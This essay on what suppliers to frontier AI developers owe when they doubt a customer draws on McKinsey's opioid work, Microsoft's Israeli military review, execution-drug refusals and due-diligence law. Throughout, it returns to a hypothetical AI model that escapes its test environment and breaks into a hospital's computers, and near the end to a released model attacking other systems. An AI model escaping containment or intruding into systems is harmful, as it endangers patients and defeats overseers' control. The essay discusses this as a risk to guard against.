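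A similar campaign over AI would have a weaker factual case, because nobody can say how much a law firm's work on a share sale adds to the risk of a catastrophe in the way scientists can measure a coal mine's emissions. The climate students also had some power because firms wanted to hire them, but AI companies currently attract lawyers. Law360's *BigLaw Talent Flows To AI Firms, Often Beyond Legal* reported in September 2026 that dozens had left top firms that year for Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

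There is also a danger in blaming firms for their clients. In 2025, President Trump issued orders punishing several law firms, partly for whom their lawyers had represented or worked with. One of them, Paul, Weiss, had its order lifted after promising $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported. Federal judges struck down the orders against four firms that challenged them. Students who turn down a job have far less power than a president, but if the public expects firms to drop unpopular clients, a government can more easily demand the same. Those clients might include a researcher who is suing an AI developer.

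No law firm appears to have faced an organised campaign in 2025 or 2026 simply for representing a frontier developer. The public disputes have been about how lawyers did the work. While defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had supported SB 53, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena demanding his private messages about the bill. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

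Critics mostly blamed OpenAI, but lawyers have a duty of their own here. Model Rule 4.4 forbids tactics whose only substantial purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden an outsider. A question about Musk's funding had some connection to the lawsuit. It is harder to see what messages about a state bill had to do with it. (Another dispute that year was merely embarrassing. Latham & Watkins, which was defending Anthropic against music publishers, admitted that Claude had put a wrong title and the wrong authors into a citation.)

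### McKinsey and Purdue

Consultants can't use the lawyers' defence. Anyone may call themselves a management consultant, the professional codes are voluntary, and no authority can take away a consultant's right to practise. Clients also have no right to a consultant. A person may be unable to use their legal rights without a lawyer, but a company that doesn't hire McKinsey can plan its own marketing. Pepper's argument therefore gives almost no support to a consultancy that helps with a lawful but reckless plan.

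McKinsey's work for Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, shows how far a consultancy can go without a code to stop it. The Justice Department counted 75 US engagements between 2004 and 2019. McKinsey kept Purdue as a client after a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 to falsely marketing OxyContin as less addictive than other painkillers.

In 2010 Purdue introduced a version of the pill that was harder to abuse, and sales began to fall immediately. Purdue found in its own study that the fall was largely due to fewer prescriptions for people who were abusing the drug and to stricter safeguards. In 2013 it hired McKinsey to find ways of raising revenue. McKinsey advised it to "turbocharge" sales, partly by concentrating on the doctors who prescribed the most, some of whom were prescribing for unsafe and unnecessary uses. McKinsey's consultants also went out with Purdue's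 sales representatives. After visiting a pharmacist who had a gun and was shaking, one consultant noted that "abuse is definitely a huge issue". The project went ahead and slowed the fall in sales.

In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to settle criminal and civil investigations of its opioid work for Purdue. Prosecutors charged its US business with a misdemeanour, conspiring to aid and abet the misbranding of prescription drugs, and a felony, destroying records to obstruct the investigation. They agreed to defer prosecution for five years, so McKinsey would avoid a conviction if it kept to the terms. The payment consists of a penalty of about $231 million, the $93 million that Purdue had paid McKinsey over fifteen years, $2 million for Virginia's Medicaid fraud unit, and about $323 million for causing false claims to government health programmes and for related allegations.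 CBS News' *McKinsey agrees to $650 million settlement with feds over opioids work* also reported some $765 million in earlier settlements with state and local governments. Together, the settlements cost McKinsey about fifteen times its fees from Purdue.

Martin Elling, a senior partner, pleaded guilty to destroying records. In 2018 he had emailed a colleague about whether they should do anything beyond "eliminating all our documents and emails". A judge sentenced him to six months in prison.

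McKinsey may not work on the marketing, sale or distribution of controlled substances during the five years. It must screen for high-risk clients, train its staff and have its managing partner certify its compliance each year. For some health-care clients, an independent expert also reviews samples of its advice. According to the Justice Department, McKinsey was the first management consultancy held criminally responsible for advice that led a client to commit a crime.

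The same charge would work against a consultancy that advised a frontier developer only if the developer committed a crime. Suppose a consultant recommends cutting safety tests from eight weeks to two so that a model can launch before a rival's. If no law sets a minimum testing period, the consultant hasn't aided anything illegal. The civil half of the settlement may be more relevant. If a consultancy knowingly wrote false safety claims that persuaded a federal agency to buy a model, prosecutors might use the same false-claims law against it.

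The case has a moral lesson even where no law applies. Good Morning America's *McKinsey to pay $650 million over role in OxyContin epidemic* reports that, according to the agreed facts, McKinsey "knew the risks and dangers" of OxyContin. McKinsey itself said only that it "should have appreciated the harm", in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Consulting Firm McKinsey to Pay $650M to Resolve Criminal Opioid Probe* (2024). Either would be enough for complicity on Lepora and Goodin's account. By designing the sales plan, McKinsey did far more than a company that sold Purdue office paper. A consultancy that plans how to sell a model faster for a developer whose last model escaped should expect people to judge it the same way if something goes wrong.

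### Selling the models as well as advising

The largest consultancies now have closer ties to frontier developers than McKinsey had to Purdue, because they also help sell the developers' products. *OpenAI Seeks 'Both Large And Small' Partners* (Haranas, 2026) described a three-tier partner programme that OpenAI planned to start in July 2026. Its members include Accenture, PwC and Bain, and OpenAI's head of partnerships also named McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group as firms that were "getting deep with us". Anthropic has its own programme. Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would give more than 470,000 staff access to Claude, and Accenture planned in December to train about 30,000 people to use it.

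A consultancy in such a programme is the developer's customer and sales channel as well as an adviser. This position lets it make people safer. When it installs an agent in a hospital, for example, it can restrict what the agent may change and make sure somebody reads the logs. Few other companies in the chain can do this. But the consultancy also brings in revenue that pays for the next model, and its staff have a reason to recommend installing something.

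The first conflict is with the consultancy's own clients. A hospital that asks whether it needs an AI system, and from which developer, wants an adviser with no stake in the answer. A consultancy should tell the hospital what each developer pays or offers the consultancy in return for sales. Disclosure may not help much, though, when most of the other big firms have similar ties. A smaller adviser with no partnership might serve the hospital better.

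Another conflict arises when a consultancy works for a developer and its regulator at once. From 2014 to 2017, McKinsey assigned consultants to projects for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for Purdue around the same time, although it had told the FDA that its policy prevented this. It admitted that it had not informed the agency of the overlap. Governments also hire consultancies for advice on AI, so they should ask which developers' products the consultants advising them are also selling.

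Accenture's arrangement is the most delicate. Under a partnership announced on 18 September 2026, its AI business, Faculty, will place evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They will test the models, try to break their safeguards and assess their alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

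Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. That candour is welcome, but Accenture's other business may be a bigger problem than the fee. Accenture also earns money by installing Claude for its clients, and a damaging evaluation could hurt that work. A harsh judgement of Claude might also help OpenAI, whose products Accenture sells too. Even if the evaluators are honest, colleagues elsewhere in the company may hope for a particular result.

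Accounting firms have also faced this conflict of interest. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but no such law applies to AI evaluators.

Consultancies may lose some of this business anyway. *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic's new AI venture* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic is moving into advisory work itself. A consultancy that declined to install Claude in a badly prepared hospital might then see Anthropic's own advisers do it. That makes refusing less effective, but it also lets the consultancy sell advice from people who don't make the product, which Anthropic can't easily offer. The consultancy can sell such advice only if it stops taking rewards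 for recommending Claude. Accenture could begin by publishing, next to each evaluation, how much it earned that year from installing Claude.

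## What should a supplier do when it doubts a customer?

Most suppliers see far less of a developer than Accenture's evaluators, who will see much of what happens inside Anthropic. A supplier with doubts typically has one or two worrying facts, a contract it wants to keep and no legal rule to follow. The most widely accepted advice is in the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not legally binding, but later laws and standards have borrowed their vocabulary.

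### Causing, contributing and being linked

The principles ask companies to carry out due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm connected with their business. What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved:

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A labelling firm traumatises its own workers | Stop, and help to put the harm right |
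| It contributes to the harm | A cloud provider bills one training run as two, so that the developer can avoid a safety law | Stop contributing, use its leverage to reduce what remains, and help to put the harm right |
| It is directly linked to the harm | A model escapes from a data centre full of a chip maker's standard chips | Use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm, with no duty to compensate |

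Leverage is the supplier's ability to change what its customer does.

Under the UN principles, a supplier that contributed nothing to a wrong still has to act if a business relationship directly links its product to the harm. Theories of complicity lack this category of being directly linked. On Lepora and Goodin's account, such a supplier has nothing to answer for. The UN principles' position is close to Young's idea of responsibility without guilt.

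The line between contributing and being linked is harder to draw. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives examples in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. In one, a company sells software that monitors workers, with too few safeguards, to a buyer with a record of illegal union-busting, and so contributes to what follows. In another, a university obtains the same software for research and secretly uses it on its own staff. The seller does not contribute to that, because it had no reason to expect it.

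By this standard, a cloud provider is probably only linked to a developer's first escape. If the provider knows that the developer then repeats the failed test with the same precautions, it looks more like the seller of the monitoring software. The OECD also warns that a company's link to a harm may become a contribution if the company keeps dealing with a harmful partner and takes no steps to reduce the risk.

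### From asking questions to leaving

One example is the Californian developer whose model escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's computers. The developer plans to run the test again unchanged, and its cloud provider has heard about the plan.

The provider should begin by asking questions. The OECD's guidance expressly covers suppliers of AI inputs, and OECD lists data annotators, cloud and compute providers, chip makers and investors among them. (It does not name law firms or consultancies.) When a supplier's checks mark a developer as high-risk, OECD recommends asking it:

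- which standards on responsible AI it has committed to;
- what serious risks it has found, and how it decided which to tackle first;
- what it has done or plans to do about them, and by when;
- how it will measure whether that worked;
- how it will help anyone it harms.

A developer's public-relations staff could answer many sensible questions, so a supplier such as a cloud provider should also ask what failed last time, what has changed since and who outside the project has checked the changes. If the answers are thin, the supplier can turn to academic studies or firms that rate AI safety while it keeps pressing the developer.

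If the answers are bad, the provider can use its leverage. It might raise the matter with the developer's engineers and then its board, make future capacity conditional on improvement, go to a regulator, or warn that it may leave. In this case, it could offer the next 10,000 chips only once an outside evaluator confirms that the test environment holds. The OECD notes that even after delivery, a seller can withhold services its product relies on, such as updates and technical support.

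A supplier with little leverage should try to get more. The UN suggests offering incentives or working with others, and a provider could, for instance, cut the price of machines used for safety tests. A small labelling firm has less to offer, so it might do better to ask whether the developer's cloud provider or chip maker has already made these checks. The OECD calls such companies "control points", because many others depend on them, and argues that checking them first saves everyone else from repeating the work.

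The UN treats leaving as a last resort. It advises a company that has no leverage, and can't get any, to consider ending the relationship after weighing the harm that leaving would do. It expects faster action when the other party is causing severe harm. It also makes some allowance for a "crucial" relationship, which it defines as one that supplies something the company can't reasonably get elsewhere. Oracle might call OpenAI crucial because of the money, but the allowance doesn't literally apply, because OpenAI is Oracle's customer and the definition is written for buyers. Even in a crucial relationship, a company that stays should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and should accept the consequences to its reputation, finances and legal position.

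Following these steps one at a time could take months, and the developer may want to run its test next week. The provider should refuse machines for that test immediately and negotiate about everything else afterwards. The OECD accepts that a harm can be severe enough to justify ending a business relationship without a long attempt at reform.

### Why the EU's law mostly misses customers

A company that ignores the OECD's standards may face a complaint at a National Contact Point, a government office that can mediate but can't impose fines. The best-known attempt to make due diligence compulsory is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which originally applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) raised those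 thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. A foreign company is now covered if its turnover inside the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. The 2026 directive also removed the EU-wide civil liability regime, as Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) explains. Governments have until 26 July 2028 to write the new version into national law, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I package published in OJ* (2026).

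Microsoft, Amazon and Google are surely big enough for the directive to cover them, but it would rarely require them to examine a developer as a customer, because it applies only to a company's "chain of activities". That chain includes nearly everything upstream that goes into a product or service, but the only downstream partners it includes are those that distribute, transport or store the company's product on its behalf. A developer that rents machines to train a model does none of those things. The directive also excludes the distribution of export-controlled products, such as some advanced chips, once a government has authorised the export.

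If OpenAI's European sales are large enough, it will therefore have to look into the firms that label its data. Microsoft will have no duty to look into OpenAI as a cloud customer, but it may have to look into OpenAI as a supplier, because it builds OpenAI's models into its own products. Leaving out most customers was a political choice. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Will the EU turn a blind eye to human rights impacts* reported during the negotiations that the Commission had proposed covering the whole value chain, as the UN and OECD standards do, and that some member states were strongly resisting duties covering customers.

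One part of the directive would still be worth copying. If other measures fail to prevent a harm, a company must not take on new business with the partner and must suspend existing business where the law governing the contract allows it. The company must give reasonable notice before suspending, and it need not suspend if it expects this to do manifestly more harm than the problem. Member states must make suspension an option in contracts governed by their law. Without such a rule, a provider that suspends a developer on safety grounds risks a claim for breach of contract.

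### Victims nobody can name

The UN tells companies to study "specific impacts on specific people". This is practical for three dozen labellers in Nairobi, but harder for the botnet Amodei imagines, which might never exist and could hurt anyone if it did.

Parts of the UN's method apply well here. It ranks harms by their scale, how many people they affect and whether they can be repaired, and a catastrophe would score as high as possible on all three. A company that can't consult the people at risk may consult independent experts instead.

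Remedy works poorly here, since after a large enough disaster there may be nobody able to pay and few people left to compensate. Tracking is difficult too. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the probability of ten years without one is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90 percent. If the chance is 0.1 percent a year, the probability is about 99 percent. A supplier that had seen ten years without a catastrophe would therefore have learned very little about which figure was right. It would do better to count smaller failures, such as escapes from testing.

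The standards also disagree about whether probability should affect which harms a company addresses first. When a company can't address every harm at once, the UN tells it to start with the most severe, or with those that would become irreparable if it waited. Taken literally, this puts a one-in-a-billion chance of a million deaths ahead of the near-certain trauma of forty labellers, although the expected number of deaths is only 0.001. The OECD and the EU rank harms by both severity and likelihood, which is more reasonable but requires someone to estimate the likelihood. The OECD doesn't help companies do this for catastrophes, because it describes its guidance as "risk-agnostic" and leaves each company to choose its own priorities.

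In OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a coalition of campaign groups called the guidance's failure to identify AI's risks "a serious gap". The gap is serious for suppliers because a chip maker that puts the chance of catastrophe at zero, as Huang came close to doing, could follow every step of the guidance without ever asking about catastrophe. A supplier would find it much harder to avoid the guidance over the hospital break-in, which had identifiable victims, so it could start by treating every escape as a harm in its own right.

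### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). A review that Microsoft had published in May found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a new review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy, and noted that its standard terms prohibit the kind of use reported.

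Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the company's review to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Reviewers read Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They found evidence about the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's story. Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions but kept up its cybersecurity work for Israel. SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit*, relaying the Associated Press, reported that the review had confirmed mass surveillance, which goes further than Smith's statement.

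Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not look at without breaking its promises to customers. Microsoft's business records were enough to support a suspicion once someone else had raised it, but Microsoft had apparently not become suspicious from those records alone. A cloud provider that relies only on its own records might miss a dangerous training run in the same way, so it needs a channel for its own staff or the developer's to report concerns.

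According to the Guardian, the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. If the report is right, most of the data was gone weeks before Microsoft cut off any services. Microsoft ended its own contribution, which matters on any theory of complicity that considers what the supplier itself did, but this probably did little for the people whose calls the unit had recorded. A provider that announces a review and takes six weeks to finish it gives the customer time to move its data. For a training run, the provider could save a copy of the evidence and pause the machines before announcing anything.

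### Drug makers and executions

Drug companies have been refusing to supply executions for fifteen years, so there is much more evidence about what their refusal achieved.

Until 2009 most American executions began with sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that only Hospira made in the United States. Hospira stopped production that year because of trouble with an ingredient. It planned to start again in Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none of the drug would be used in executions. Hospira couldn't give one and left the market in January 2011. States switched to another sedative, pentobarbital. In July 2011 its Danish maker, Lundbeck, began selling it through a distribution system that excluded prisons in states that carried out executions. That December the EU restricted exports of such drugs. Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, introduced similar controls in May 2016,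 and by then no approved manufacturer was openly selling drugs for executions.

States went looking for substitutes. Some bought from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and passed laws to keep the sellers' names secret. Texas has used compounded pentobarbital since 2013. Others tried different drugs or different methods. The Death Penalty Information Center's counts show what happened to the total:

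| Year | Supply | Executions |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Hospira stops making thiopental | 52 |
| 2011 | Hospira leaves the market and Lundbeck blocks prisons | 43 |
| 2016 | Pfizer adds its controls | 20 |
| 2021 | Shortages continue during the pandemic | 11 |
| 2024 | Alabama carries out the first execution with nitrogen gas | 25 |
| 2025 | South Carolina begins using a firing squad | 47 |

Executions had been falling since 1999, when there were 98, so the drug makers may not deserve the credit for the fall to 20. Juries had also become less willing to impose the death penalty, and new death sentences dropped from over 300 a year in the mid-1990s to about 50 in 2015. By 2025 executions were close to their 2009 level, with Florida carrying out 19 of the 47.

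Individual states are better evidence. South Carolina executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024, mainly because it couldn't get the drugs, and started again after a 2023 law hid its suppliers' identities. Ohio's governor has repeatedly postponed executions, partly out of fear that drug companies would stop selling to other state agencies. In Missouri, refusal delayed an execution by only seven weeks. The state planned to execute Allen Nicklasson on 23 October 2013 with propofol, a common hospital anaesthetic that came mostly from Europe. The governor called off the execution when it seemed that the EU might restrict exports, which would have hurt ordinary patients. Missouri then found a compounding pharmacy and executed him on 11 December.

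Refusal can also push a customer towards something worse. Several states turned to midazolam, a weaker sedative, and in July 2014 Arizona took nearly two hours to kill Joseph Wood with a drug combination that included it. A developer that lost a careful cloud provider might likewise move to one that doesn't check its customers.

### How quickly could a developer move?

Refusing to sell should be more effective against a frontier developer than against Texas, which needs only a few grams of pentobarbital for an execution. One pharmacist willing to sell in secret can supply a whole state with the drug, but no secret seller could supply 100,000 chips.

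But the large developers avoid depending on any one supplier. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud alone until early 2025, then signed contracts with several others. If a provider left, a developer could shift its most important work to the rest within days or weeks and put other projects on hold. If it rented equal amounts of computing power from four providers and one left, work that would have kept all four busy for 90 days would take the remaining three 120 days.

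Replacing the lost capacity takes longer. When OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon in November 2025, the companies aimed to have all the machines running by the end of 2026, about fourteen months later. That deal was for an expansion, and a developer in an emergency might get capacity faster, but new data centres need power and chips that other customers have often reserved.

If Nvidia refused further orders, the developer would keep its existing chips, so at first it would only lose the ability to expand. It would also have to adapt its software to another chip design. Anthropic has already done much of that work, but a developer that has written everything for Nvidia's chips might need months.

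One cloud provider's refusal would therefore probably delay a large developer by weeks. That delay is too short to stop a project, but it may give the developer time to repair a faulty test environment if the provider makes the repair a condition of resuming service. A developer is also more likely to give way to a demand for a specific repair than to an attempt to end frontier development, just as Ohio gave way more easily than Texas because its governor was less determined.

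### What to put in the contract

The UN advises companies to begin due diligence early, because how they structure a contract can raise or lower the risk. Starting early also makes practical sense for a supplier, because it has the most leverage before it signs, when the developer still needs the machines and nobody has ordered them yet.

Each of the terms below would help a cloud provider, and each has a rough precedent:

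| Term | Possible wording | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety commitment | The developer will follow its published safety framework in all work on these machines | Microsoft's ban on using its services for mass surveillance of civilians |
| Audit right | Before a dangerous test, an outside evaluator will inspect the containment and tell the provider whether it passed | European banks' right to inspect their cloud providers |
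| Notice of incidents | The developer will tell the provider within 24 hours if a model leaves its test environment | US hospital contractors' duty to report leaks of patient data |
| Right to suspend | After an escape, the provider may pause training until the evaluator approves a repair | Amazon's right to suspend customers who endanger others' security |

The precedents for audits and notice involve customers checking the companies they pay. Here the supplier would be checking a customer, and a developer could fairly object that its supplier has no business inspecting it. Using an outside evaluator partly answers that objection and also keeps the developer's secrets from a provider that competes with it.

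A supplier may not need to negotiate for the right to suspend a customer. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets it suspend an account immediately upon notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon or anyone else. That would seem to cover a customer whose model broke into a hospital's computers from Amazon's machines. But frontier developers negotiate their own contracts and keep most of the text secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they have had this clause removed.

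Chip makers can use software licences to restrict what buyers do with chips they already own. Since 2017, the licence for the software that runs Nvidia's GeForce chips, which are sold mainly for gaming, has barred most use in data centres. Nvidia's motive was presumably commercial, since it sells more expensive chips for data centres. A safety condition would be much harder to enforce, because Nvidia can't see how a developer tests its models.

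The closest thing to a real safety clause was the joint Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft and OpenAI set up to review major releases. In 2024 Microsoft, the supplier in this arrangement, acknowledged to the New York Times that it had tried out an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. The two companies also agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people across most work. They needed the panel because money and intellectual property depended on the answer. Companies that let outsiders judge a model's abilities for commercial reasons can hardly argue that it is impossible to let them judge its containment.

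A supplier with power over a release can also be sued over it. The estate of Suzanne Adams is suing Microsoft partly for allegedly allowing the release of a risky model. A supplier's lawyers may therefore prefer a right to suspend that is used only after an incident, because a right to approve makes the supplier partly responsible for every release.

### Who made them regulators?

If suppliers start to judge their customers, a few companies could decide which models exist. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Supply Chains* that concentration may allow a handful of companies at the top to act unilaterally in ways that affect everyone below them. Amazon exercised this kind of power in January 2021. Days after the attack on the US Capitol, it suspended Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, because of posts that encouraged violence. Parler got about a day's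 notice and was offline for roughly five weeks.

Smith answered this sort of complaint when he told staff that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to sell. The law does give Microsoft that choice, but his answer is less reassuring when so few companies dominate the cloud market.

A provider can do more to deserve trust by publishing its conditions in advance, applying them to every large developer and leaving the technical judgement to an outside evaluator. It should also keep to conditions that have little to do with politics, such as whether a test environment is secure, which is an engineering question, rather than whether a social network's posts are acceptable. The provider will still have some private power, which legislators could reduce by setting the conditions themselves. But renting out machines for the unchanged test is also a decision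 that an unelected provider makes for other people, including the hospital's patients.

### Refusing together

Suppliers would have much more leverage if they acted together, but competition law limits this. In the United States, a company may generally choose its own customers if it decides alone, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer is a boycott, which may be illegal even if its purpose is good. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, arguing that copying was wrong. The Court held the boycott illegal anyway and described the guild as an "extra-governmental agency", which is the same objection as the complaint that suppliers who refuse customers act as unelected regulators.

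In 1978 the US Supreme Court also rejected a safety defence, from engineers who claimed that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed buildings. Courts have since become more willing to weigh the benefits of a joint refusal to deal. They are least lenient when the companies involved control something their rivals need, a description that fits chips and cloud capacity fairly well.

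The OECD is more optimistic. It quotes its guidelines for multinational companies, under which "credible responsible business conduct initiatives are not inherently in tension" with competition law. It advises companies to ask competition authorities when in doubt, to be open about what they are doing and to build the initiative into their existing compliance programmes, but concedes that openness won't protect an anticompetitive agreement. American companies have reason to be careful, because in 2024 Texas and other states sued three large investment firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shareholdings together to cut coal production in the name of climate goals.

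Suppliers can still cooperate without agreeing to refuse anyone. They could draw up a common test of containment and a common list of questions, with each company free to decide what to do about the answers. They could also lobby together for a law, since the Supreme Court has protected such lobbying since 1961, even when the law would hurt competitors. Refusing the same customer at the same time is not in itself an agreement. Parler alleged that Amazon had conspired with Twitter, but a federal judge found too little evidence and declined to order Amazon to restore the service.

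### What happens to the users?

A sudden cut-off would hurt people who had nothing to do with the dispute. A clinic that relies on the developer's model to write up its notes, for example, would lose that help the same day the developer lost its supplies.

The drug makers faced the same difficulty, since pentobarbital also treats epileptic seizures. Lundbeck kept supplying hospitals but refused prisons. A cloud provider could make a similar distinction by putting training and public use on separate accounts. After an escape from testing, it could pause the training account, keep a copy of the half-trained model so that the work isn't lost, and leave the released models running, so the clinic might never notice. If it withdraws fully, it should give users time to move, as the European Union requires of companies that suspend a partner.

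None of this helps if the released model is the one breaking into other people's computers. The provider then has to switch it off at once, and the clinic will have to write its own notes until the developer fixes the model.
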